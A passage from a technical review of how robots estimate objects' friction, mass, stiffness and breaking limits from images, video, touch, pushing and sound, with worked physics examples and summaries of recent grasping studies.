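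Chance in training also affects the scores. Paul and colleagues repeated a shorter training run with four random seeds, and the average ratio score for friction ranged from 0.767 to 0.847. NeRF2Physics scored 0.736 in its original paper. The team also used these six measurements to compare versions of the network, which tends to favour the version they kept. They did leave one setting unchanged, even though a different value gave a better friction score, to avoid tuning on the test data.

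### What a network can learn from a table

PhysVGGT's friction and density labels can take only as many values as the table has rows. If a new rubber mat and a worn, polished one are both labelled "rubber", they get the same friction coefficient. Training would penalise a network that used the polish to predict a lower value for the worn mat, because that prediction would be further from the friction label.

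A second part of the training rewards the network for ranking pairs of pixels correctly, such as rubber above steel for friction. It ignores pairs whose labels differ by less than 2% of the scale. Two patches of the same material have identical friction labels, so the training doesn't teach the network which of two rubber surfaces is more slippery.

The network's output is consistent with looking up values by material. For example, it gives a table's steel legs high density and low friction, and its wooden top different values. In one demonstration, Paul and colleagues did the reverse, recovering material names by matching the four predicted values to a material database. They attribute their inaccurate mass estimates, which they calculated by multiplying density by volume, partly to coarse density labels.

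A system that recognised materials well and repeated a typical friction value for each would also do well on six different objects, so the good score on real surfaces does not show whether a system can detect variation within a material. Testing that would need, say, 20 rubber surfaces with measured friction, ranging from new to worn, and a check that the predictions put them in the right order. The existing six objects give only 15 pairs to compare. NeRF2Physics ordered 12 of them correctly, while GPT-4V ordered seven correctly, about what guessing would give.

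This limit affects some outputs more than others. The mass branch learned from real weights, so it can pick up differences between two wooden chairs if they are visible in the image. Hardness labels can vary within a material because the VLM gave a range for each part, and VoMP's labels can vary for a similar reason. But this variation comes from the VLM's estimates. Paul and colleagues could compare hardness with 31 measured points, but nobody has checked by measurement whether the variation in Young's modulus or density is correct.

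### Whether appearance holds more than the material

One could argue that the labels are at fault rather than the images. A worn sole looks smoother than a new one, and an overripe banana turns brown. A network trained on enough photographs of individual objects, each paired with a measurement, could learn to use such signs.

The mass results support this, since the branch that learned from real weights did better than the calculation from table densities. For other properties, though, visual signs often narrow the possibilities without identifying the value. In *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to pick the only ripe avocado out of four, two green and two dark. Colour ruled out the green ones, but the dark ones looked equally ripe and could be told apart only by squeezing.

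More training pictures may also help only a little. When Paul and colleagues increased the number of training objects from 500 to 7,225, the log error for mass fell only from 0.633 to 0.574, and the average ratio score hardly changed.

Video adds real physical information, because the way an object moves depends on its properties. Suppose a box slides down a tray tilted at angle θ with acceleration *a*. Its friction coefficient against the tray is

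μ = tan θ − *a* / (*g* cos θ)

If a video shows a box sliding down a tray tilted at 30 degrees and accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the robot can calculate that the coefficient of kinetic friction between them is 0.40. It needs no table of materials, and the value is specific to that box and tray. Mass cancels out of the calculation, so the video does not help the robot estimate the box's weight.

Estimating stiffness from deformation has a similar limit. If a person presses a cushion, the video shows how far it sinks but not how hard the person is pressing. If an object vibrates freely, the frequency depends on its stiffness divided by its mass, so a soft, light object can move exactly like a stiff, heavy one. To tell them apart, the robot needs to know the force or the mass.

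A VLM would also have to read distances and accelerations accurately from the video. *QuantiPhy* (2025) tests VLMs on numerical questions about motion, but it does not cover mass or friction.

### What a camera cannot settle

Some facts leave no reliable trace on the surface.

| Hidden fact | Example | Estimate at risk | Clue that sometimes helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | A full and an empty drinks can | Mass | A broken seal or a straw |
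| Hidden crack | A mug cracked beneath its glaze | Breaking force | None until the crack reaches the surface |
| Coating | Black paint over steel or plastic; a thin film of clear oil | Density, stiffness or friction | A chip or worn edge |
| Imitation material | Plastic printed with wood grain; a wax apple | Density, stiffness and breaking force | A seam or a repeated pattern |

Lin and colleagues tested whether a robot could find the empty can among four. Two cans were sealed, and two, including the empty one, were open with straws in them. A robot controlled by Gemini 3.1 Pro performed poorly when it had to rely on sight, although the model could reasonably rule out the sealed cans. In a separate test on five objects between 13 and 963 grams, VLM estimates of mass were far too high for an empty can. Giving the model the object's name and the raw torque readings from the arm's joints did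 not solve the problem.

If an empty can and a full one look identical in the images, a better model cannot remove the error in estimating their weights. The empty can weighs about 13 grams and the full one about 345 grams. A robot that has to give one estimate for both should choose their geometric mean, √(13 × 345), or about 67 grams, to minimize the largest factor by which it could be wrong. That estimate is about five times the empty can's weight and one fifth of the full can's.

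## Measuring stiffness, mass and friction by touching, pushing and lifting

A robot can tell whether a drinks can is full or empty by lifting it a few millimetres off the table, but not from a photograph. An empty can pulls down on the gripper with about 0.13 N and a full one with about 3.4 N. Touching and pushing reveal other properties, such as stiffness and friction, each at a particular moment during the contact.

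| Property | Contact | When it shows | What the robot measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness and Young's modulus | Squeezing or pressing | From first touch until the grip is firm | Force and indentation, plus contact area for the modulus |
| Mass | Lifting | Once the object has left the table | Load on the wrist, or sideways pull on the fingertips |
| Mass | Pushing | While the object is speeding up | Force and acceleration |
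| Friction with the finger | Gripping too lightly to hold the object | At the onset of slip | Sideways force divided by pressing force |
| Friction with the table | Pushing | While the object slides at a steady speed | Pushing force divided by weight |

A mass estimate also depends on when the robot measures the load on its wrist. The load is less than the object's weight while the table still carries part of it, and about 10% more than the weight if the arm is accelerating upwards at 1 m/s².

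Friction has two rows because a push shows the friction between the object and the table, but the grip-force formula uses the friction between the object and the finger.

### From a press to a modulus

Researchers have used GelSight fingertips to estimate hardness for about ten years. According to *TactEx* (Verstraete, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Yuan and colleagues began in 2016 with a numerical model based on how the brightness of the tactile image changed with force. In 2017 they replaced it with a neural network that took a sequence of tactile images as input, and later work has often used that network as a baseline.

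TactEx, a recent system, judges the ripeness of fruit by pressing a GelSight sensor onto it and taking eight images, moving 0.25 mm between them. The first-contact image is subtracted from an early image and from the last one. A network uses the two results to estimate hardness on the Shore 00 scale, which is meant for very soft materials. Verstraete and colleagues pretrained the network on about 5,000 older GelSight samples, then fine-tuned it on 280 presses of seven objects, mostly rubber cubes. On objects left out of the fine-tuning, the typical error was 4.3 points and the rank correlation with the true hardness was 0.88. Without pretraining, the error was 9.4 points and the correlation was 0.21.

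The system was better at ranking fruit by hardness than at measuring it. The median readings for a soft, a medium and a hard avocado were 61.7, 63.5 and 65.3, a spread smaller than the typical error. The order was still correct, as it was for the mangoes, limes, tomatoes and bananas. The limes differed by only 0.3 points, and their p-value of 0.011 was slightly above the team's significance threshold of 0.01, although the team describes every comparison as significant. Each median came from 20 presses on a single fruit, far more than a robot would normally make before picking something up.

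A robot can also calculate the modulus from physics. When a flat fingertip presses on a rounded object, they first touch at a point, which widens into a disc as the force grows. A soft object gives a wide disc and a deep indentation for little force. The curvature of the object matters as well, since a marble makes a smaller patch than a football of the same material. Hertz contact, a nineteenth-century theory of curved elastic bodies pressed together, relates these quantities:

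*A* = π (3*FR* / 4*E*\*)^(2/3)

Here *A* is the contact area, *F* the force, *R* the effective radius of curvature and *E*\* the combined modulus of the object and the fingertip. The theory also gives *R* = *A*/(π*L*), where *L* is the distance by which the two bodies press into each other. Substituting this removes the curvature, which the robot would otherwise have to know:

*E*\* = (3*F* / 4*L*) √(π/*A*)

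A load cell gives the force and a visuotactile sensor gives the area and indentation. The last step is to take out the contribution of the fingertip, using

1/*E*\* = (1 − ν²)/*E* for the object + (1 − ν²)/*E* for the fingertip

where ν is Poisson's ratio. Beveridge and Nayar, who measured produce this way, give their sensor's gel a modulus of 245 kPa and a Poisson's ratio of 0.48. Suppose such a finger presses with 0.5 N, makes a patch of 47 mm² and sinks in by 0.5 mm. The combined modulus is about 194 kPa. If the object has the same Poisson's ratio, which the robot has to assume because it cannot see the object bulge sideways, the object's own modulus is about 380 kPa.

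The method is less accurate for objects much stiffer than the gel. An object with a modulus of 1,000 kPa gives a combined modulus of 256 kPa, and one with a modulus of 2,000 kPa gives 284 kPa, because most of the deformation is in the gel in both cases. If the robot overestimated the combined modulus for the softer object by 10%, it would calculate the object's modulus as nearly 1,900 kPa instead of 1,000 kPa. The theory also assumes a solid, smoothly curved object, so it does not describe the wall of a drinks can.

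### Why a soft object needs less grip

Contact area also affects friction. Two hard surfaces touch only at the tips of their roughness, but a soft surface deforms into the gaps, and the larger area of real contact resists sliding even without extra pressure. Beveridge and Nayar therefore add a term to the grip formula:

μ*F* + τ*A* = *mg*

In this version, *F* and *A* are totals for both fingers, and τ is the interfacial shear strength, the sideways force that each unit of contact area can resist. If τ*A* is negligible, the formula reduces to the one for rigid objects. The τ*A* term lowers the required grip most for light, soft objects.

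To measure μ and τ, they held each item in the gripper and opened the fingers until it slipped, recording the force and contact area just before the slip. Each test gave one equation with two unknowns, so they repeated it at several places on the item, where differences in curvature gave different areas for similar forces, and found the values of μ and τ that fitted best. They also weighed each item on a kitchen scale, scanned its shape, and squeezed it to find its modulus. The data set, Squash, holds these values for the 270 fruits and vegetables.

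### Estimating the properties during the grasp

A robot in a packing plant doesn't have time to run these tests on every peach. Beveridge and Nayar built a system that estimates the same four values (modulus, mass, μ and τ) while the robot is picking the item up.

1. A camera identifies the kind of item, and the software draws 512 candidate sets of the four values from the class prior.
2. For each candidate, the software uses Hertz contact and the formula above to calculate the least force that would hold the item.
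3. As the fingers close and begin to lift, a neural network scores each candidate by how well it fits all the tactile images and force readings so far.
4. The software turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with candidate *j* getting the weight exp(*S*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*S*ₖ), where *S* is the score.
5. The gripper aims for the weighted average of the candidates' forces.

The software updates the target force 250 times a second, setting it to the weighted average of the forces the candidates need. Suppose there were only three candidates, which needed 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 N and started with equal weights. The gripper would aim for 1.33 N. If lifting then indicated that the item was heavy and the weights changed to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the target would rise to 1.72 N. Averaging is not cautious, because this target would still be too low if the third candidate were right.

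The 512 candidates stay the same throughout a grasp and only their weights change. A peach much harder than any candidate would therefore get a poor estimate, however clear the touch data were.

To train the network, Beveridge and Nayar simulated 200,000 grasps of items from Squash, varying the items' shapes and properties and adding noise to the sensors. The network learned to score an item's true values above 127 other sets of values drawn from the same class. The simulator was reasonably accurate for this purpose, as its minimum grip forces had a correlation of 0.94 with those measured on real produce.

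They then tested the system on 5,000 simulated grasps of items that were not in its training data. The forces in the table are averages per finger. Excess is force above the minimum needed to hold the item, and shortfall is force below it.

| How the gripper sets its force | Error | Excess | Shortfall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3 N | 2.18 N | 2.07 N | 0.10 N | 100% |
| Class average | 0.70 N | 0.22 N | 0.48 N | 89% |
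| Tightens when a network detects slip in the tactile images | 0.88 N | 0.47 N | 0.41 N | 97% |
| Estimates the four properties | 0.51 N | 0.21 N | 0.33 N | 95% |
| The same, without a class prior | 0.61 N | 0.23 N | 0.38 N | 94% |
| The same, with the wrong class prior | 0.62 N | 0.21 N | 0.40 N | 93% |
| The same, without the τ*A* term | 0.62 N | 0.24 N | 0.38 N | 94% |

The constant 3 N grip never dropped anything, but it was well above the 1.9 N at which Han's blueberry began to give way. Compared with using the class average, estimating the properties mainly reduced the shortfall in force. The average excess force was almost the same, although the peak force exceeded the ideal by only 0.39 N, compared with 1.63 N for the class average. The uncertainty ranges for the two methods' force errors overlap, as do those for their success rates. Reacting to slip prevented drops at least as well,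 but used a firmer grip.

In the wrong-prior test, the system used the values for a different kind of produce, such as apples for an apricot. Its success rate fell by only two percentage points, so touch made up for most of the mistake. However, apples and apricots are fairly similar, and the test did not cover confusing a fruit with, say, a glass ornament.

The system estimated some of the four properties much better than others. The correlation between estimate and truth was 0.88 for mass, 0.65 for elasticity, 0.57 for shear strength and only 0.28 for the friction coefficient, which means the friction estimates account for about 8% of the variation in friction. The average percentage errors were large for all four, from 44% for shear strength to 56% for elasticity and friction. The calculated force can be better than these errors imply, because different combinations of properties can produce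 the same touch signals and need a similar grip. But an engineer could not rely on the friction estimate for another task, such as sliding the item down a chute.

Beveridge and Nayar also tried the system on 29 real fruits and vegetables, gripping each one three times in different places. After every grasp, the robot loosened its fingers until the item slipped, to measure the minimum force needed for that grip. The system generally applied this force or slightly more, and its excess force was closer to zero than when the robot used a constant force or the class average. On a nectarine, the elasticity estimate settled as the fingers closed, and the mass and friction estimates settled during the lift. Errors were larger for items whose properties were far from their class average. The system must be told where to grip, and it assumes that an item has the same properties all over, which is often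 untrue of ripening fruit.

### One push without a force sensor

A robot can learn about an object's mass by pushing it across a table, which avoids the risk of dropping it. Most earlier systems needed a force or tactile sensor to do this. *PhyPush* (Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) used only the speed of the robot's hand, which any robot arm can calculate from the motion of its joints.

The arm tries to push the object at a constant speed. On impact the hand slows down, and the object starts to move according to

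pushing force − μ*mg* = *ma*

so the first moments of the push depend strongly on mass. Once the object slides steadily, its acceleration is zero and the pushing force equals μ*mg*. A neural network receives 60 speed readings, covering 0.6 seconds from the impact, and estimates the mass and the coefficient of kinetic friction with the table. Its training penalised estimates that did not fit these two laws when combined with the true forces and accelerations from the simulator.

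Pushing an object at a steady speed lets a robot estimate only the product of the object's mass and friction coefficient. A 1 kg object with a coefficient of 0.4 resists the push with 3.9 N, and so does a 2 kg object with a coefficient of 0.2. A robot that overestimates one property therefore tends to underestimate the other. When Fujii and colleagues trained the network without the physical laws, it showed this pattern on a real robot, underestimating mass and overestimating friction.

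They trained the network on 12,550 simulated pushes of a 15 cm cube, with a mass of up to 2 kg and a friction coefficient of up to 0.5. They then compared the network with an earlier method that uses measured forces and the object's speed. The errors below are scaled so that those for mass and friction can be compared.

| Test objects | Method | Mass error | Friction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | With force data | 0.004 | 0.013 |
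| Within the training range | PhyPush | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| Outside the training range | With force data | 0.161 | 0.187 |
| Outside the training range | PhyPush | 0.146 | 0.153 |

The method with force data was clearly better under conditions within the training range. PhyPush estimated friction more accurately for cubes that were both heavier and rougher than any in training, but the method with force data was more accurate when only one of those properties was outside the range.

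The team then used the network on a real arm without retraining it, in 47 combinations of objects, loads and surfaces. The versions trained with physical laws followed the measured values more closely than the version trained without them, including on a tin can and other objects not used in training. The team averaged the estimates from ten pushes for each combination, so the results don't show how far off the estimate from a single push can be, which matters when a robot pushes only once.

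The method needs a flat surface, a push in line with the centre of mass, and an object with evenly spread mass. A half-full bottle or a box with its contents on one side would turn as it moved. How much the hand slows down presumably also depends on the arm and its controller, so using a different robot would probably require retraining the network.

### Learning from human hands

People adjust their grip to an object without thinking about it, and Liu and colleagues trained ViTacPhys on recordings of this. One person, wearing pressure sensors on three fingertips and a camera on the wrist, grasped each of the 60 objects 30 times. The person lifted the object straight up in half of the grasps and swung it from side to side in the other half. Swinging makes the load on the fingers vary with the object's mass. The network takes one-second clips of these 1,800 grasps as input.

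The method estimates stiffness as a number, and mass and friction as low, medium or high. Its accuracy depended on how closely the test objects resembled the training objects.

| Test | Mass class correct | Friction class correct | Stiffness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grasps of familiar objects | 97.2% | 98.8% | 5.5% |
| New objects of familiar kinds | 87.5% | 97.5% | 9.1% |
| New objects, after training on one object of each kind | 49.2% | 56.9% | 16.8% |
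| Look-alike pairs, with a robot hand | 78.0% | 82.7% | 19.0% |

The network may have reached 97.5% accuracy on friction, despite the poor friction results elsewhere, by recognising slippery materials by sight, since its pressure sensors cannot measure sideways force. When Liu and colleagues removed the camera frames from the input, friction accuracy fell to 84.4%, whereas removing the pressure maps reduced it only to 91.5%. The lower score on look-alikes, where appearance is a poor guide, fits this explanation. Predicting a friction class is also easier than predicting a coefficient, and a robot that has to calculate a grip force would need to know the range of coefficients within each class.

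The estimates helped a robot hand grasp objects. Liu and colleagues added them to a policy trained on remote-controlled demonstrations and compared it with ACT, a similar policy that doesn't use them. They counted a grasp as clean if the hand held the object for more than five seconds without dropping or visibly crushing it. On the look-alikes, the new policy's clean success rate was 38.9 percentage points higher than ACT's. Its success rate was 83.4% when grasps that held the object but squashed it were included. That rate rose by 8.3 points, or three grasps in 36, when the team used measured properties instead of estimates.

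### Is a separate probe worth the time?

A robot can also examine an object before trying to pick it up. *Probe-to-Grasp Manipulation Using Self-Sensing Pneumatic Variable-Stiffness Joints* (Tran, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that needs only an air-pressure sensor to do this. Each finger has a soft, air-filled ring around its joint. A valve locks the air in, so when the finger presses on an object and bends, the air has less room and its pressure rises. A table of earlier measurements converts the pressure into a force. The software divides this force by the distance the finger has closed to get a relative stiffness.

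The value is relative because the closing distance includes how far the finger bends as well as how far the object compresses. The value can rank objects or places on an object, but another gripper could not use it. The team tested the measurement on three rubber cubes, two with similar stiffness (51 and 55 N/mm) and one much stiffer (202 N/mm). The gripper distinguished them best with the rings at 60 kPa and a closing distance of about 30 mm.

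The robot then probed a banana at ten places along its length. Two neighbouring places, at a black spot on the peel, were clearly softer than the others, so the robot could choose to grip elsewhere. On an orange, it found softer places at three of the angles it tried. Tran and colleagues used only one banana and one orange, and they do not report how many grasps succeeded or damaged the fruit. Air leaks and the coarse pressure sensor also make the readings less repeatable, as does soft material's tendency to respond differently when loading and unloading.

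Beveridge and Nayar argue that probing as a separate step takes too long when speed is critical. But a single probing squeeze can add little time to a task, and it can also improve the result only slightly. *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* (2026) describes a gripper that stops closing when its force reaches *F* = ε*kD*, where *k* is the fruit's stiffness, *D* is its width and ε is the maximum allowed compression as a fraction of *D*. Adding one probing squeeze lengthened the procedure from 40 to 41 seconds and raised the success rate from 84% to 85%.

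A gripper handling fruit succeeded 92% of the time when it used an estimated stiffness and 84% when it assumed the lowest stiffness in the range. The average damage rate was 0% both ways. The low assumption did no harm with the softest fruit, but it made the grip too weak for the stiffest, where success was 76% instead of 91%. The stiffness measured from a single squeeze was only 78% of the stiffness at the final grip. One possible reason is that, in Hertz contact, force grows with indentation to the power 1.5, so a curved object feels softer to a light touch than to a firm one.

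Estimating during the grasp takes almost no extra time, but by then the robot has already chosen where to grip, so it would discover a banana's soft spot by squeezing it. A separate probe is therefore most useful when the result could change where the robot grips or whether it lifts the object at all. Otherwise, a short lift is a good compromise for most objects. Beveridge and Nayar's simulated robot made its estimates after raising the object by 2 mm, a height from which few things would break.

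### Why friction stays hard

A firm grip gives the robot almost no information about friction. If two fingers hold an object still, each carries half its weight, whatever the friction coefficient. The robot learns only that the coefficient is at least

*mg* / (2*F*)

where *F* is the force per finger. For the 0.20 kg cup from the earlier example, held at 4 N per finger, this minimum is 0.245. The cup pulls on each finger with 0.98 N whether it is dry, with a coefficient of 0.5, or wet, with a coefficient of 0.25. If the robot loosened its grip to 2 N, the dry cup would stay and the wet one would slide. To measure the coefficient, the robot has to get close to dropping the cup.

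Just before an object slips on a soft fingertip, the edge of the contact patch begins to slide while the centre still sticks. This brief warning is small and easy to miss. When Beveridge and Nayar made their simulator coarser, so that this early slip was less visible, μ and τ became harder to identify. They also compared ways of detecting slip on a scale where random guessing scores 0.04 and a perfect detector scores 1. A simple rule based on shear scored 0.05, and a network that used the tactile images scored 0.80.

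Even when a robot detects a slip, it gets only one equation containing both μ and τ, and it cannot repeat the test at several places during a single grasp.

A less risky test leaves the object on the table, so the robot can't drop it. The robot presses one fingertip on the object, then drags the fingertip sideways until it slips. Ignoring any adhesion, the sideways force at that moment divided by the pressing force gives the coefficient of friction between the finger and the object. The test only works if the finger slips before the object does, so it fails on a light cup standing on a smooth table.

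## Estimating how easily an object breaks

A robot can weigh a cup many times, but measuring its breaking force destroys it. A factory that handles thousands of identical cups can afford to break a sample. If it breaks 19 cups from a batch, the chance that the next cup is weaker than all of them is 1 in 20. Food is also cheap enough to break. *Learning Bimanual Scooping Policies for Food Acquisition* (2022) describes a two-armed robot that learned from examples of broken food to recognise fragile items and to notice when a piece was about to break. It scooped 14 kinds of food without breakage in 85.7% of trials. A household robot cannot break its owner's glasses to learn how strong they are, so it needs indirect evidence.

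### Kinds of damage

| Kind of damage | Examples | Force reading as the fingers close | When the damage shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle fracture | Drinking glass, eggshell | Rises, then drops suddenly | At once, unless the crack is very fine |
| Yielding (a permanent change of shape) | Drinks can, business card | Levels off or drops | At once, as a dent or crease |
| Bruising (crushed tissue under intact skin) | Apple, banana | Often changes very little | Hours or a day later |

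Cracks in brittle objects usually start at a scratch or other flaw, so two glasses of the same model can break at very different forces. "Brittle" describes how something breaks, not how much force that takes. A thick ceramic mug is brittle, but it withstands a grip that would flatten a paper cup. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated safety benchmark, simplifies this distinction by giving brittle objects lower damage thresholds. In its model, mechanical damage builds up whenever the load exceeds the threshold, and builds up faster in brittle objects.

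Stiffness does not predict any of these kinds of damage. A stiff eggshell cracks when stretched by well under 1%, while soft rubber can stretch to several times its length before tearing. Han measured the business card as about twice as stiff as a silicone block (0.89 versus 0.42 N/mm). The card creased permanently when the gripper squeezed it too hard, whereas silicone springs back.

The limit also depends on where the force acts and over what area. A force of 5 N produces an average pressure of 50 kPa over a 100 mm² fingertip pad and 5,000 kPa over a 1 mm² corner.

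The faster a finger is moving when it touches an object, the more force it exerts on the object as it stops. If a finger of mass *m* hits an object of stiffness *k* at speed *v*, and the motor neither pushes nor brakes, the peak force is about *v*√(*mk*). A 0.2 kg finger moving at 0.1 m/s would hit a soft object of 1 N/mm with 1.4 N and a stiff one of 100 N/mm with 14 N. Slowing the finger to 0.01 m/s would reduce the force on the stiff object to 1.4 N.

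A robot can break an object even when it has an accurate estimate of the object's breaking force. *FORGE-plus* (2026) describes assembly tests in which each part had a hidden breaking force. When the controller received a force limit just below the true value, it still broke half of the fragile parts, because the contact force overshot the command.

According to the review *Deformable and Fragile Object Manipulation* (2025), vision is often not enough to detect internal stress, and the stress at which damage starts is hard to predict with either physics-based or learned models. An object's fragility can also change during handling, as when tissue softens.

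### Asking people which object is more fragile

People can often judge from a photograph that a wine glass needs more care than a screwdriver. *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces PhysObjects, a data set of such judgements and the one behind the avocado comparison in *DeliGrasp*. It has 39,600 crowdsourced and 417,000 automated annotations of household objects, covering properties such as mass, material and fragility. Only about 2,250 crowdsourced pairs of objects, each judged by three people, and 2,600 automated pairs concern fragility.

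Each person saw two objects and chose the more fragile one, or answered "equal" or "unclear". The instructions defined the more fragile object as the one a person would handle more carefully to avoid breaking it. At least two of the three people agreed on 93.6% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 53.1%. For the automated pairs, the team put water glasses and televisions in a high-fragility tier, and keys, dumbbells, screwdrivers and kitchen knives in a low-fragility tier. Software then labelled every object in the high tier as more fragile than every object in the low one.

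The team used these comparisons to fine-tune InstructBLIP, a VLM. They asked it whether an object was fragile and calculated a score, *s*, by dividing the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no". The predicted chance that a person would call object 1 more fragile than object 2 is

*s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

Scores of 8 for a vase and 2 for a mug give an 80% chance that a person would choose the vase as more fragile. Scores of 80 and 20 give the same chance, so the model can learn relative fragility from these comparisons, but not how much force would break either object.

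Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on fragility from 78.4% to 94.6%, although the test had at most 57 pairs. Accuracy fell to 83.8% when the team reworded the question.

Gao and colleagues then let GPT-4 query the model while planning 51 tasks, which also involved material, mass and other properties. GPT-4 produced correct plans for 33.3% of the tasks without a VLM, 56.9% with the original InstructBLIP and 88.2% with the fine-tuned version. On a real robot, the fine-tuned model raised the number of successful tasks from four to nine out of ten. One of those tasks was to move the most fragile object aside. The team made sure the robot's movements would succeed, so the results measure the quality of the plans, not whether the robot gripped objects gently.

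Ranking objects by fragility can help a robot decide what to move first or where to slow down, but it isn't enough to set a grip limit. A wine glass ranks as more fragile than a mug whether their limits are 1 and 2 N or 10 and 100 N. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their model's outputs are not tied to physical quantities.

Judgements based on appearance can be wrong in either direction. A person may think a toughened glass is more fragile than it is, which could lead a robot to hold it too loosely, or think a mug with a hidden crack is stronger than it is.

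### Simulating the stress inside an object

A simulation can show where a grip concentrates stress without breaking a real object. *GRIP* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of 100,000 simulated grasps of 1,200 objects by soft two-fingered grippers and rigid robot hands. For soft objects, the data set records the deformation and stress throughout each grasp.

Such simulations are usually too slow to run while a robot closes its fingers, so the team trained a neural network to predict the stress from the object's shape and the gripper's position. They used eight bowls and eight mugs, with about 200 to 250 grasps per object, and kept two bowls and two mugs for testing. The average error, as a share of the highest stress in the object, was 8.9% for bowls and 7.2% for mugs.

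If most of a bowl carries a tenth of the peak stress, an average error of 8.9% of the peak is almost as large as the typical stress. The average error over the whole object can also be small even when the error at the peak is large, and breakage depends on the peak.

Ma and colleagues also compared the predictions with four real grasps of 3D-printed bowls and mugs. The network predicted 2.17 times as much average stress in one bowl grasp as in the other, and the first bowl deformed more. The two mug grasps also matched the prediction. The team made these comparisons by eye and didn't measure the stress in the real objects or break any of them.

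An engineer also needs the material's strength to turn stress into a force limit. If each newton of grip produces a peak stress of 2 MPa and the material fails at 30 MPa, the limit is about 15 N. A scratch that halves the strength reduces the limit to 7.5 N. The simulated object has no scratches or hidden cracks unless someone adds them, so the calculated limit will tend to be too high for worn objects.

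The network predicts von Mises stress, which combines the stresses at a point into one number. Engineers use it to predict when metals and other ductile materials will yield. It is less suitable for glass and pottery because it doesn't distinguish tension from compression, and these materials are much weaker under tension.

Park and colleagues go a step further in their simulations and calculate a damage force as well as a lifting force for each grasp. They use the two forces to score how difficult an object is to grasp safely:

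*D* = 1 − average of [ln(damage force / lifting force) / ln(ceiling / lifting force)]

The ceiling is a reference force of at most 20 N. If the damage force is higher than the ceiling, the score uses the ceiling instead. With a ceiling of 20 N, an object that takes 1 N to lift scores 0.46 if damage starts at 5 N and 0.77 if it starts at 2 N. The score averages over different grasps because an object can be safe to hold in one place and fragile in another.

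### Listening for damage

Some objects make a noise when a robot squeezes them too hard. Nakahara and Calandra (2025), in *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, used such noises to train a robot hand to grasp gently without measuring its grip force, which is difficult with several fingers. Their test object was a soft toy that makes a sound when squeezed hard.

The robot grasped the toy 1,500 times over 25 hours with its thumb and middle finger. In each trial, it gripped the toy and recorded images from a camera and two visuotactile sensors. It then changed its grip at random while a microphone recorded for three seconds. If the sound exceeded a set volume, the software labelled the grip as not gentle. The robot then lifted the toy to test whether the grip was stable.

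| | No loud sound | Loud sound |
|---|---|---|
| Held the toy | 364 | 385 |
| Failed to hold the toy | 609 | 142 |

More than half of the grips that held the toy also set off its sound. The team trained a network to predict both outcomes from the images and a proposed change of grip, so the robot could avoid setting off the sound. The robot compared 100,000 possible grips, kept those predicted to be more than 95% likely to be gentle, and chose the one most likely to hold the toy.

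In 100 real attempts per method, the robot's grips were both stable and gentle 17 percentage points more often with this network than with one that used only the camera, and 44 points more often than when it gripped at random. The network also predicted both outcomes correctly for about 88% of the recorded samples. That figure may be too high, because the team made six samples from each trial and the class counts suggest that some trials contributed samples to both training and testing.

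The network erred more towards gripping too hard than too gently. In one round of testing, it predicted a gentle grip for 12% of the grips that made a loud sound, and a loud sound for 4% of the gentle ones. The 95% threshold should reduce the first kind of error, which is more dangerous.

Nakahara and Calandra used a squeaking toy as a convenient stand-in for a fragile object, but did not test whether sound predicts damage. A peach can bruise silently, so a robot that relied on sound would set its limit too high. The robot's own noise can cause the opposite error. It contributed to the network classifying grips as not gentle even when the fingers had missed the toy.

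*SAFE* (2026) uses sound to detect real fractures. Its controller adjusts the grip when a microphone picks up slipping or cracking. The robot made 46 attempts with each of three controllers, using five kinds of object. The controller that used sound succeeded in 91.3% of attempts, compared with 71.7% for a constant weak grip, which broke nothing but let objects slip, and 60.9% for a constant strong grip, which let nothing slip. However, the microphone can pick up a crack only once the object has started to break. Loosening the grip may then stop the crack from spreading, but that is too late for an egg whose shell must stay intact.

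### Squeezing until the object starts to give way

Han's robot searches for the limit by touch, without a camera or any earlier data about the object. Each finger has a thin pressure sensor that costs less than $5. It measures only the force pressing into the finger, and its reading also depends on how that force is spread and on the forces recently applied. A rubbery pad over the sensor spreads the force. The robot converts the last five readings into a force estimate using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. Han trained the model on 2,000 readings paired with measurements from an accurate load cell.

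The robot then goes through a fixed sequence of states, which engineers call a finite-state machine.

1. The fingers close slowly until both read at least 1.25 N, which counts as contact.
2. The gripper squeezes the object several times and calculates its stiffness from the change in force and the distance the fingers move.
3. It sets an initial force of up to 5 N, with more force for stiffer objects, and lifts the object.
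4. It lowers the commanded force by 2% at a time. If the measured force falls more than 25% below the command, the software registers a slip and tightens the grip. The average over several slips becomes the lower limit.
5. The software sets a provisional upper limit, using the smallest of three values: the stiffness times an allowed deformation, a fixed multiple of the lower limit, and the gripper's maximum force.
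6. The gripper raises the force by 2% at a time towards that limit. If the object gives way, the measured force falls behind the command. When the gap reaches 20% or 25% (Han gives both figures), the software records the measured force as the upper limit. If the object does not give way, the provisional limit stands.

The table shows the limits for some of the test objects.

| Object | Stiffness | Lower limit | Upper limit |
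|---|---|---|---|
| Tofu | 0.02 N/mm | 0.5 N | 1.3 N |
| Marshmallow | 0.09 N/mm | 0.7 N | 1.5 N |
| Tomato | 0.28 N/mm | 0.8 N | 2.6 N |
| Business card | 0.89 N/mm | 0.8 N | 2.6 N |
| Maple seed | 1.11 N/mm | 0.9 N | 3.6 N |
| Rock | 2.52 N/mm | 1.1 N | 4.3 N |
| Aluminium block | 3.11 N/mm | 1.8 N | 7.1 N |

The last column appears to mix measured values with calculated ones. The business card started to buckle at 2.6 N, far below its provisional limit of 8 N, and it creased permanently when the robot skipped step 6. The rock cannot have started to yield at 4.3 N, so its figure almost certainly comes from the formula in step 5. This underestimate makes the robot grip more gently, which does no harm here because 1.1 N is enough to hold the rock.

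After finding the limits, the robot varies its grip for 25 seconds and trains a second Gaussian process to predict the force from recent finger positions. A controller uses these predictions to plan five steps ahead, 100 times a second, while keeping the predicted force *F* within

lower limit + βσ ≤ *F* ≤ upper limit − βσ

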